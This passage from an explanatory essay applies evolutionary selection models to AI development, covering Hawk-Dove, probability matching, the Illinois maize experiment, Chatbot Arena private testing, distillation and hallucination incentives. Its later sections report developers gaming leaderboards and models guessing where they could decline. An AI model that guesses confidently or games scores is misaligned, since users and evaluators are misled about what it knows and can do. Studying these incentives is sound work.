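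Pollett also analyses the case without mutation, where the types with the lowest death rate take over. If several types tie, the equations keep their relative shares constant indefinitely. In a finite population, chance can still eliminate tied types. In one simulation with room for 9,999 individuals, three types tied for the lowest death rate, and all the others had disappeared by about time 12. The three coexisted until about time 1,465, when one died out. A second died out at about time 10,674.

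In another of Pollett's simulations, the type with the lowest death rate was missing at the start, and two weaker types came to share the population. When Pollett added 10 individuals of the missing type to the 1,980 others, that type eliminated both weaker types by time 12. So adding a new type can reduce variety if it is much better than the existing ones.

### When the rarer behaviour does better

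In all these cases the success of a type depends only on its own trait. In the Hawk-Dove game it also depends on how common the two moves are, so selection is frequency-dependent. Two players compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove backs down, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 6. Two doves get 1 each on average. A hawk takes the full 2 from a dove, which gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, so each averages −2.

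Let $\alpha$ be a player's probability of playing hawk and $x$ the mean of $\alpha$. Playing hawk gains 1 against a dove and loses 2 against a hawk, so the strength of selection is

$$s = (2-1)(1-x) + (-2-0)\,x = 1-3x.$$

Selection favours hawks when hawks make up less than a third of all moves, and doves when hawks make up more. The mean therefore goes to 1/3, which is the value of the resource divided by the cost of the injury. Karev shows that the accumulated selection $w$ then stops at a finite value. From a uniform start, the previous section's formula gives a mean of 1/3 at $w = -2.15$, where the variance has fallen from 0.083 to 0.067. Players who never fight end up 8.6 times as common as players who always do, but no strategy disappears. Karev calls this "selection of everybody", as opposed to selection of the fittest.

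Selection stops once the mean probability of fighting is 1/3, because hawks, doves and players who mix the two in any proportion then earn the same.

The payoffs determine the mean, but the variance depends on the starting population. Karev starts the game from two populations, one in which hardly anybody plays hawk and one in which almost everybody does. Both have a variance of 0.010, and both end at the distribution just described, with a variance of 0.067. A third population, which starts in a narrow hump around one half with a variance of 0.005, moves to one third and stays as narrow as before. A population in which everybody plays hawk exactly a third of the time would not change. So selection in this game does not eliminate variety, but it does not restore variety that the population has already lost. A finite population would also still lose types by chance, as happens with Pollett's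 tied types.

Not every reward for being different preserves variance. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) includes a model in which success falls with the squared distance from a best value, and a further term can reward individuals either for resembling the population's average or for departing from it. This term changes how fast the mean moves, but it does not appear in the equation for the variance. Without mutation, the variance falls as $1/t$ even when the term rewards nonconformity. The extra reward is linear in an individual's own trait, so it pushes the whole population in one direction, while the squared penalty, which Hawk-Dove lacks, keeps removing both tails.

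With more than two kinds of behaviour, variety may repeatedly fall and recover. In *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair (2025) study two competing species whose success depends on each other's make-up. Earlier work had found that diversity always persists if each species has only two types. Rabani and colleagues construct an example with three types each in which, from almost any starting point, diversity repeatedly drops arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that diversity repeatedly recovers in any such system without a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of single types in which changing one gene would bring no advantage. A single measurement of low variety in such a system could have been taken during a temporary low.

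### Shared risks and moving targets

An individual that always makes the best bet can belong to a family that dies out. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a result of this kind, called probability matching, which Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published in 2011.

In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and the state is the same for everybody. One action succeeds in the first state, which occurs with probability $p$, and the other action succeeds in the second. Say that an individual leaves two offspring if its action succeeds and none if it fails. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability $f$ of taking the first action. A large lineage therefore grows by a factor of $2f$ in the first state and $2(1-f)$ in the second. Growth over many generations is a product of such factors, so its long-run rate is the average of their logarithms:

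$$\log 2 + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

The derivative is $p/f - (1-p)/(1-f)$, which is zero at $f=p$. The fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as that action succeeds.

When $p=0.7$, a lineage that always takes the first action has the highest expected number of offspring in any one generation, 1.4 per individual, compared with 1.16 for a lineage with $f=0.7$. But the lineage that always takes the first action dies out in the first bad generation, and its chance of surviving ten generations is under 3%. The lineage with $f=0.7$ grows fastest in the long run, by about 8.6% per generation. A lineage with $f=0.5$ stays level, and one with $f=0.9$ shrinks by about 7% per generation, although it takes the better action more often than the lineage with $f=0.7$.

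The result depends on individuals sharing the same risk. If each individual faced an independent draw of the environment, a large lineage would always have some successes, its growth would follow the simple average, and selection would favour $f=1$.

Probability matching does not preserve variance between lineages. Suppose many lineages start with values of $f$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 70 of the next 100 generations are in the first state. The values of $f$ across the population are then centred on 0.70, with a variance of about 0.002. The population still collapses, but onto a mixture instead of 0 or 1. The remaining variety is within each lineage, where 70% of individuals do one thing and 30% another, much as five copies of model C would still give varied answers.

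If developers use a test to choose models, the test conditions take the place of the environment. A test that always presented the first state would favour $f=1$ however often the second state occurred in use. Lo and Zhao also analyse AI agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the ones an evaluator selects. If the evaluator has the wrong target, behaviour converges on that target, and trying more variants only speeds up the convergence.

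In Pathiraja and Wacker's model, moving the best value over time does not keep a population varied, because the position of the best value does not enter the equation for the variance. Without mutation, the population narrows just as fast as it would around a fixed best value. Since the mean moves at a rate proportional to the variance, it follows the best value more and more slowly. With mutation, the mean ends up a fixed distance behind. For $k=4$ and $m=0.01$, that distance is 0.5 when the best value moves 0.1 per unit of time.

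Changing conditions can preserve different types if the population keeps a store of old ones. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness* (McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of *Linanthus parryae*, a plant whose white flowers have an advantage in years of heavy rain and a disadvantage in other years. Its seeds survive in the soil, so a colour can persist without doing well every year.

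### A century of selection in maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, in an experiment that is still running. He established four strains from a single variety, Burr's White, and selected them for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports that for most of the experiment the breeders kept about one ear in five, most recently 12 out of 60. If each ear had produced exact copies of itself, a strain would have become uniform within a few generations.

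The table's starting values come from Dudley, and the values for generation 50, the 1949 crop, come from Leng and Woodworth, in *Illinois chemical strains*. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports the approximate results of a century of selection shown in the last column.

| Strain | Start | Generation 50 | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
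| High oil | 4.7% | 15.4% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| High protein | 10.9% | 19.5% | 32% |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 4.9% | 4% |

Dudley reports no progress in either of the low strains after generation 76. Oil content was nearly zero by then, and *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the low-oil limit to measurement and the low-protein limit to physiology. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein strain had reached the minimum protein level at which seeds are viable.

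The spread among ears changed much as the bounded model would predict. A 1929 analysis found that, after 28 generations, the standard deviation had risen in the high strains and fallen in the low ones. The original maize was much closer to the floor than to any ceiling, like the population in the previous section in which hardly anybody defected. The match is not conclusive, because the standard deviation rose less than the mean in the high strains and fell less than the mean in the low ones, and some of the change may only reflect the tendency of larger quantities to vary more.

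Even at the floor, the strains kept some genetic variance. At generation 65, Dudley and a colleague found significant genetic variance for both oil and protein in all four strains, though less in the low strains than in the high ones. Each strain also responded to selection in the opposite direction, which requires genetic variance. Breeders began this reverse selection on part of each strain after generation 48. Three of the four responded within two generations, and the low-oil strain, which hardly changed at first, had made significant progress about twenty generations later.

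The mean of a selected trait can stop changing before its variance is gone. In the high strains, the genetic variance for the selected trait did not differ significantly between generations 69 and 98. Heller (2018), in *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*, followed the high-protein strain to its 116th cycle. By then the strain no longer seemed to respond to selection, but the variance in its grain nitrogen, a measure of protein, had not decreased. Two populations taken from the strain at cycle 100 also responded to selection for lower protein, although one may have accidentally crossed with an older low-protein line.

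### Why the maize kept its variance

Many genes each have a slight effect on these traits. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil strains that revealed at least 50 regions of the genome contributing to the difference, none accounting for more than 2% of it. For protein, Dudley gives an estimate of 173 genetic factors. With so many genes involved, two ears can have the same oil content for different genetic reasons, and selecting for the total puts only weak pressure on any one gene.

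Sexual reproduction then turns these hidden differences back into visible ones, as described by the infinitesimal model, a standard account of traits that depend on very many genes. In *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2023), the offspring of two parents vary around a family average, and how much they vary does not depend on the parents' trait values. Two parents with extremely high oil content therefore have offspring that differ from one another as much as the offspring of parents with less oil do.

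In the simplest version of the model, with fully inherited traits and unrelated parents, this reshuffling supplies half of the original variance each generation. Keeping the top fifth leaves 22% of the variance among the parents. Averaging the parents in pairs halves that to 11%, and reshuffling adds 50%, so the next generation has 61%. If breeders make the same cut every generation, the variance settles at about 56% of its original value. Even if all the parents had identical trait values, their offspring would have 50% of the original variance. Without reshuffling, repeating the cut takes the variance toward zero.

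But the maize parents were related. Heller notes that by cycle 17 each strain traced back to a single founding ear, with many pollen donors. Dudley puts the inbreeding coefficient (the probability that an individual's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy) above 0.8 in every strain by generation 70. In the infinitesimal model, variance shrinks in proportion to relatedness, which would leave less than a fifth of the usual supply of variance.

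So reshuffling may not be the whole explanation. Favourable gene variants were probably uncommon in Burr's White, with estimated frequencies of 0.20 for oil and 0.24 for protein, so their spread may have added variance, as in the breeding simulations of the previous section. Dudley also suggests that epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on others, may have been important. New mutations are a third candidate. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes them as the best explanation for a similar experiment with flour beetles, whose genetic variance declined only a little over 130 generations of selection on pupal weight. Researchers have not settled how much each of these contributed in the maize, and Heller points out that the original Burr's White is no longer available for comparison.

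Some populations do seem to have lost the variance on which selection acts. McFarlane and colleagues used records of 2,981 red squirrels in the Yukon from 1987 to 2011 to estimate how far lifetime reproductive success, the number of offspring a squirrel has in its lifetime, depends on inherited differences. Success varied widely, with a mean of 1.1 pups and a standard deviation of 3.5, but its estimated heritability was about 0.0005, with a 95% credible interval that reached 0.07. Theory predicts low heritability for reproductive success because it is always under directional selection. The squirrels' other traits could still vary a great deal, as long as the inherited differences had little overall effect on success. The estimates that McFarlane and colleagues list for other wild populations range from 0 to 0.36, so low heritability is not universal.

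### What to look for in AI

Each of these conditions can be checked for AI models, at least in principle.

| Condition | Effect on variance | What to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trait has no limit and returns do not diminish | Constant if the trait is normal, until the population runs out of better types | Whether a behaviour has a maximum, and whether scores keep rising with more of it |
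| Returns diminish | Falls as $1/t$ around a middle value | Scores that level off or drop when a behaviour goes too far |
| Only top scorers survive | Falls at once, to 17% if a tenth survive, but by less if the score tracks the trait loosely | How many candidates developers or buyers keep, and how closely the behaviour follows the score |
| Copies differ from their parents | Settles above zero if selection confines the trait | How much behaviour changes from one release to the next, and whether different developers' changes go in the same direction |
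| Offspring combine unrelated parents | Stays at half or more of the original in the simplest model | New models that draw on several different predecessors instead of one |
| The rarer behaviour does better | Existing variance can last, apart from losses by chance | Whether a model gains users by behaving in a way that few others do |
| Everybody faces the same changing risk | Falls between lineages, but each lineage keeps a mixture of behaviours | Variation between runs of one model, and tests that cover changing conditions |
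| Old types remain in store | Types that do badly for a while can return | Whether older models stay available after newer ones replace them |

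## Whether AI development is selection in the model's sense

The model's equations require a population, something that passes from parent to copy, a kind of success that determines the number of copies, and a source of new variation. AI development has more than one candidate for each. The Illinois breeders always knew which ears were the parents and what they were selecting for, but neither is obvious with AI models.

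### What gets copied

When a model gains customers, its developer runs more copies of it. The copies are exact because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. This is the population in the five-model example, where each model counts in proportion to its use, and the replicator equation suits it well. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) similarly treats the lineage as what lasts while running copies come and go. A lineage gains or loses capacity according to what it earns on its compute, the processing power it uses. By that measure, a model that scores slightly lower than the leader but costs half as much to run could overtake it. A benchmark score affects this population only to the extent that use depends on the score.

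In the other possible population, each model counts once, however many people use it, and copying means making a new model from an old one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, combine the two. They describe lineages that replicate through deployment and through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computational resources, capital and attention. None of this requires an AI system to intend to reproduce.

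Copying from one model to the next is inexact because developers retrain models to make them different. Mutation in the earlier equations went equally often in both directions, whereas developers' changes usually have an aim. If several developers share an aim, their changes can narrow the population even without selection, but variety can grow if their aims differ.

Vallier assumes that innovation is rare, so selection has time to sort the existing types before new ones arrive. That assumption is hard to reconcile with events on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on 20 November, and another Gemini model was in first place a day later. A model that loses first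 place can stay on sale, but the faster new models arrive, the more of the change in a population comes from replacement and the less from shifts in use among existing models.

### Where a score can choose

| Point of choice | Candidates | What happens to the losers |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Saved versions of one model, called checkpoints | The developer drops them |
| Private testing | Variants that one developer has trained differently | They never reach the public |
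| Release | A finished model, or a few | The developer holds them back or reworks them |
| Purchase | Models from all developers | Their share of use shrinks |
| Copying | Possible base models, and possible teachers for distillation | They leave fewer descendants |

Different developers' models compete with each other only when people choose which to buy or copy. The other choices are made within one company and have surprisingly little effect on the differences between companies.

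If many developers each train 27 variants and release the top scorer, and each developer's variants have normally distributed scores, the released variants will on average score about two standard deviations above their developer's mean. Variation within developers then adds only about a quarter as much variance to the released scores as it would if each developer released a variant at random, but the differences between developers' means remain. If those differences account for four fifths of the total variance before selection, selection reduces the total by only 15%.

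### Twenty-seven private variants

The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who examined records of two million votes on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private models between January and March. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

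These counts show that strong selection was possible, but not how much took place, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores to check whether Meta released its best one. They also point out that the version on the leaderboard is not guaranteed to be the one that customers can use. If it is not, even strong selection on the leaderboard does not change the models in use.

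The researchers estimated how much private testing raises a score by simulating it and then trying it themselves. (Several of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.) The simulation is hard to use because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In the trial, which is clearer, they submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

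The gap between the two identical copies must be luck. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true score on average, and choosing it would not change how the released model behaves. The 38-point gap between the two different variants is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference, though one pair is weak evidence. Selection can act only on real differences, so the pressure on behaviour is weaker when luck accounts for more of the spread in scores, however many variants a developer tries.

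LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that all developers may test several variants before release, within the limits of the system, and that the bias from choosing the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived after release. According to the news site The Decoder, LMArena also disputed that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage. In an earlier reply, it had stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The software developer Simon Willison found that disappointing, because a company could still pick that model from among dozens and leave the other scores unpublished.

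Fresh votes make the ranking fairer, but they don't remove the selection. They correct for luck, since a variant that won by chance will fall back. But a variant that won because users prefer how it behaves will keep its lead, and the company will release it with that behaviour.

### Signs of weaker pressure

If developers select hard for the benchmarks they advertise, their models should do better on those than on others of similar difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested this using a statistical model fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The statistical model places AI models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. An AI model's expected score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

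For the test, the researchers split benchmarks from 2024 or later by whether any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a result on them. Nine had a reported result and ten did not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is between two and three months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps of that size often enough that the result was not statistically significant (the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, averaging 0.22).

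This is evidence against large-scale gaming, but it isn't strong. Nineteen benchmarks give a test little power to detect a modest effect, and the researchers avoided collecting data on models that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark. Google DeepMind, which funded the work and employs two of the researchers, is also one of the eight developers. The result doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, because Chatbot Arena was not among the 38 benchmarks.

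More importantly for variance collapse, selection could be strong even if the gap were zero. If a benchmark measures general capability well, selecting for high scores on it also raises scores on other benchmarks, so no gap appears.

Ho and colleagues also found signs that developers have different priorities. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their statistical model predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Selection by different scores would preserve differences between the two companies' models, even if each company selects strictly.

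Developers also weigh several scores at once. Singh and colleagues describe how a developer near the end of a project usually has several candidates, each better at different tasks, and chooses a compromise based on many tests. The developer may then favour a candidate with a clear lead on a leaderboard. In the previous section's terms, this choice has a low correlation with any one score, so it removes less variance than the number of rejected candidates suggests.

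A developer might also decide not to release a high-scoring model because it failed a safety test. This would still be a kind of selection, since a safety test is a measurement too. But it would exclude only models that fall below a minimum standard, whereas every extra point gives a model an advantage when models are ranked by score.

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues measured how strongly buyers respond to scores. The five-model example assumed that each percentage point adds 0.1 to a model's multiplier. That figure was chosen for easy arithmetic and could be far too high.

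### Learning does the same work faster

A developer whose model scores badly can also train it to score better. In a small-scale experiment, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. In the Price equation, improvement through training belongs to the transmission term.

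Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of selection and learning in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using the model behind the probability-matching result, in which a lineage does best by taking each action as often as that action succeeds. They let the environment change, so that the first action now succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. One individual in 10,000 already takes it with probability 0.6, and all the others still follow the old optimum of 0.4. The growth that a lineage with probability $f$ loses per generation, compared with one at the new optimum $p$, is

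$$R(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

For $f=0.4$ and $p=0.6$ this is 0.081, so the rare lineage typically gains about 8% on the common one in each generation.

Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, no individual changes its behaviour, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage spreads. The rare lineage needs about $\log(10{,}000)/0.081 \approx 114$ generations just to become as common as the other lineage.

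Lamarckian evolution adds learning that offspring inherit. In each generation the common lineage closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its distance from the optimum:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \lambda\,(p - f_t).$$

Agent-directed evolution, which resembles what self-improving AI agents do, puts a search before the learning. The lineage produces $n$ variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the distance, up to a maximum of $\rho$. An evaluator keeps the best one, which then learns as before. If $U$ is the largest of $n$ random draws between 0 and 1, the two steps together give

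$$f_{t+1} - p = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U)(f_t - p).$$

Lo and Zhao simulated all three processes with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and measured how long the population's lost growth took to fall to 1% of its initial value. Darwinian evolution needed 145 generations on average, and Lamarckian evolution needed 22. The agent-directed process took only 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten. Adding variants brings diminishing gains because no single attempt can close more than half the distance.

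That order of speeds is not guaranteed. Lo and Zhao prove that Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian in the long run if $\lambda$ exceeds a threshold, 0.078 in this example. With $\lambda = 0.01$, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone. The comparison also leaves out mutation, so selection has to spread a type that starts out very rare. It also assumes that learning and search always move towards the target. It therefore shows what follows if training works well, and its speeds are not measurements of real AI development.

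Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution also remove variance in different ways. Under Darwinian evolution, one lineage replaces the other. Under Lamarckian evolution with $\lambda = 0.1$, the common lineage closes 99% of the gap in 44 generations, and the rare lineage's advantage shrinks with the gap. By the formula for lost growth, the rare lineage's share would typically rise from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000, however long the process ran. Both lineages survive, and nearly all the variance disappears through learning.

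Agent-directed evolution makes selection harder to distinguish from learning, because keeping the best of several variants is itself selection, much like the private testing on Chatbot Arena. The process is truncation selection if the population consists of variants, but learning by a company if the population consists of companies.

### When the target is wrong

The fifth theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* concerns an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best probability is 0.6, as before, but the evaluator favours variants closer to 0.5, and learning also moves the lineage toward 0.5. The lineage then approaches 0.5 at the same long-run rate as it would approach 0.6 with a correct evaluator, and more variants still speed it up. But its actual loss of growth stops falling at $R(0.5)$, about 0.020 per generation.

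In Lo and Zhao's model, the population eventually recovers, because reproduction still depends on what succeeds in the real environment. The rare lineage at 0.6 outgrows the other by about 2% per generation, so if it starts at 1 in 10,000, it needs about 450 generations to become half the population. The search gets close to 0.5 within about ten generations. The population recovers more slowly when the wrong target is closer to the right one, because the two lineages then grow at nearly the same rate.

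The correction requires both a test that guides development and a separate, real environment that determines which lineages grow. For AI models, that environment would be buyers who notice how a model performs in their own work. If buyers follow the same benchmark as developers, development and purchasing both favour the wrong target, and a lineage with better behaviour but a lower score loses share to higher-scoring ones.

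### Losing differences without selection

Learners can also become alike when nobody dies out and nobody copies anyone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, prove this for very large populations whose members start with different habits. Each member repeatedly plays two-player games against members of neighbouring populations. For every possible move, it keeps a running average of how much better that move would have done than what it actually did (its regret), and it favours moves with high regret. The variance of regrets within a population then follows

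$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}{dt} = -\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}{t},$$

so it falls as $1/t^2$.

Members of the same population face the same opponents and payoffs, so they get the same feedback. After $t$ rounds, an initial difference between two members has a weight of only about $1/t$ in their running averages, so the variance within the population shrinks roughly as $1/t^2$. Hu and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations of six games with 100 members per population. In one of them, a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes, all members of each population had the same regrets by step 14.

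This is the same $1/t^2$ rate that selection produces at a boundary from a flat starting distribution. Even a precise measurement of how fast variety disappears might therefore not show whether selection or learning is responsible. Knowing whether any types had died out, or whether the same developers had changed their models, would help.

The result applies only within a population. Two populations with different payoffs can settle on different behaviour, as two developers with different kinds of customers might. The result also depends on the learning rule, and Hu and colleagues note that differences generally persist under two other rules, Q-learning and Cross learning. AI developers also do not all receive the same feedback. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone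 can download) received 29.7% combined. Public benchmarks come closer to the condition in the proof, because every developer can see the same questions and scores.

### Copying between developers

Distillation passes behaviour from one developer's model to another's without transferring weights, and developers often don't disclose it. Ho and colleagues tried to separate distilled models from the rest, but they write that public information does not always show whether a model was distilled, even for leading models.

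Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for traces of it in the way models use tools. They gave 18 models from eight developers 150 customer-service tasks involving airlines, shops and telephone companies. Two models that both succeed will share many steps because the task requires them, so the researchers set aside every tool that all successful models had used on a task and compared the optional ones. In one exchange of goods, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 both tried to look up the customer by email first, while GPT-5 started with name and postcode, and all three completed the task. The full measure averages agreement on optional tools with similarity in the order of steps and in the reuse of earlier results.

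Pairs of models from the same developer scored on average 5.9 percentage points higher than a pair from different developers. This result has limited generality because it rests on only three pairs: two Anthropic models (87.2%), two DeepSeek models (86.7%) and one model from each company (81.1%).

The researchers' experiment is better evidence because they knew which model was the teacher. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on tasks. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, about a third of the way to full agreement at 1, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A cruder measure, which compared whole sequences of tool calls, rose by about the same amount for both, presumably because the student had become better at the tasks. So a modest amount of copying can transfer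 a particular model's optional habits.

Among models from other developers, the version of Kimi-K2 that reasons before answering was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Kimi-K2 also remained closer to Claude than to GPT-5 when the researchers used GPT-5 as the reference, which counts against the idea that the tasks made all models alike. The researchers treat this as a sign of inherited behaviour, but it does not prove that Moonshot AI trained on Claude's outputs, as Kimi-K2 could have picked up such habits from other people's data.

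The effect of copying on variance collapse depends on which models are copied. If developers copy higher-scoring models more often, copying is selection by score, and it can also spread traits that the score does not measure. Yang and colleagues did not study how developers choose teacher models. A student model can also have several teachers, or combine one company's base model with another company's outputs. This resembles the mixing of unrelated parents, which preserves variety, unless most students learn from the same few teachers.

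### Open-weight lineages and closed rivals

The mapping works best for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and train them further, so a descendant inherits its parent's weights, and the number of descendants is a natural measure of success. Many people make their own changes to the same parent, which supplies new variation in each generation. Old types also remain in store, like the seeds of *Linanthus parryae*. By Singh and colleagues' count, Chatbot Arena had quietly all but stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, and 64% of those were open-weight or fully open-source. Downloaded copies of a model survive its removal from a leaderboard, and someone can build on them years later. The role of the score is uncertain. People may choose a base model for its size, licence or familiarity as much as for its rank, and selection then acts on those qualities.

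For closed rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the replicator equation can describe how use shifts between the models on sale, provided that buyers follow the score. It is less useful for explaining where the models' behaviour comes from. Outsiders cannot copy the weights and usually cannot tell which earlier models a new one descends from. There are also so few developers that one company's decision can move the whole distribution, and the equation's smooth curves do not allow for this. A company whose model falls behind normally replaces it before its share reaches zero. In the five-model example, model A would have dwindled because its guessing rate was fixed at 0.1. A real developer that saw the same scores could retrain A to guess more, and the variance would fall with all five companies still in business.

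## Which behaviours a score can narrow

Retraining and competition can both make AI models more alike, but a score can guide either process only for behaviours related to that score. The five models differed only in their guessing rate, and guessing more raised the score directly. Real models differ in many ways. Some differences change the score, some only tend to accompany a high score, and many are unrelated to it.

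### Guessing when errors cost nothing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three co-authors prove that declining to answer is never the best choice on a question with all-or-nothing marking. Even when a model is unsure which answer the marker wants, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

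Every model therefore scores best by never declining to answer, however much it knows. Guessing is the closest match to the boundary result because more of it always helps the score and every model can reach the maximum rate of guessing.

Such marking was the norm in 2025. Kalai and co-authors looked at ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two leaderboards that combine several tests. Nine marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that admits ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, while one with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence, but influential tests are the most likely to affect which models people choose. Only one of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, is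 part of the current Intelligence Index, in a revised form.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of the questions and gets more than three quarters wrong. The company's GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but scores slightly lower on accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so the company did not simply follow the incentive to guess. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI.

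The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. Over 4,326 SimpleQA questions, all four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would keep the version without this check, which guesses instead of declining.

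### How a penalty moves the best rate

A marker can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Let $t$ be the confidence above which a model ought to answer ($t$ does not stand for time here). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

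$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t=0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns $0.8 - 0.2\times3 = 0.2$ on average, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely to be right earns $0.7 - 0.3\times3 = -0.2$, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 paper has 3.)

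To see what this does to the rate of declining, suppose that a model's confidence is accurate and varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a test. If it declines the questions it is least sure of, its average score per question is:

| Share declined | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model scores best by declining 0% of questions. With a penalty of 3, the best share is 75%, and the score falls in proportion to the squared distance from it. This is the hump-shaped payoff described in earlier sections, so selection would cluster the models around 75%.

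That assumes all the models know the same amount. A better-informed model whose confidence varies from 0.5 to 1 should decline only half of the questions under the same rule. Under accuracy-only marking, the best rate of declining is zero for every model. A penalty gives every model the same best rule for when to decline, but how often a model declines under that rule depends on what it knows. So even perfect selection under a penalty would leave some variety in how often models decline.

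Models can also adjust their guessing to a stated marking rule. When Kalai and colleagues added the rule to each SimpleQA question, the same four models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. They still did not decline often enough at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and a model that declined every question would have scored higher. The method of comparing two answers now improved the scores at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining. When the rule is stated, selecting for good scores at every penalty does not favour a fixed guessing rate, because a model that does well guesses only when guessing raises its expected score.

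### Abstention rates in 2025 and 2026

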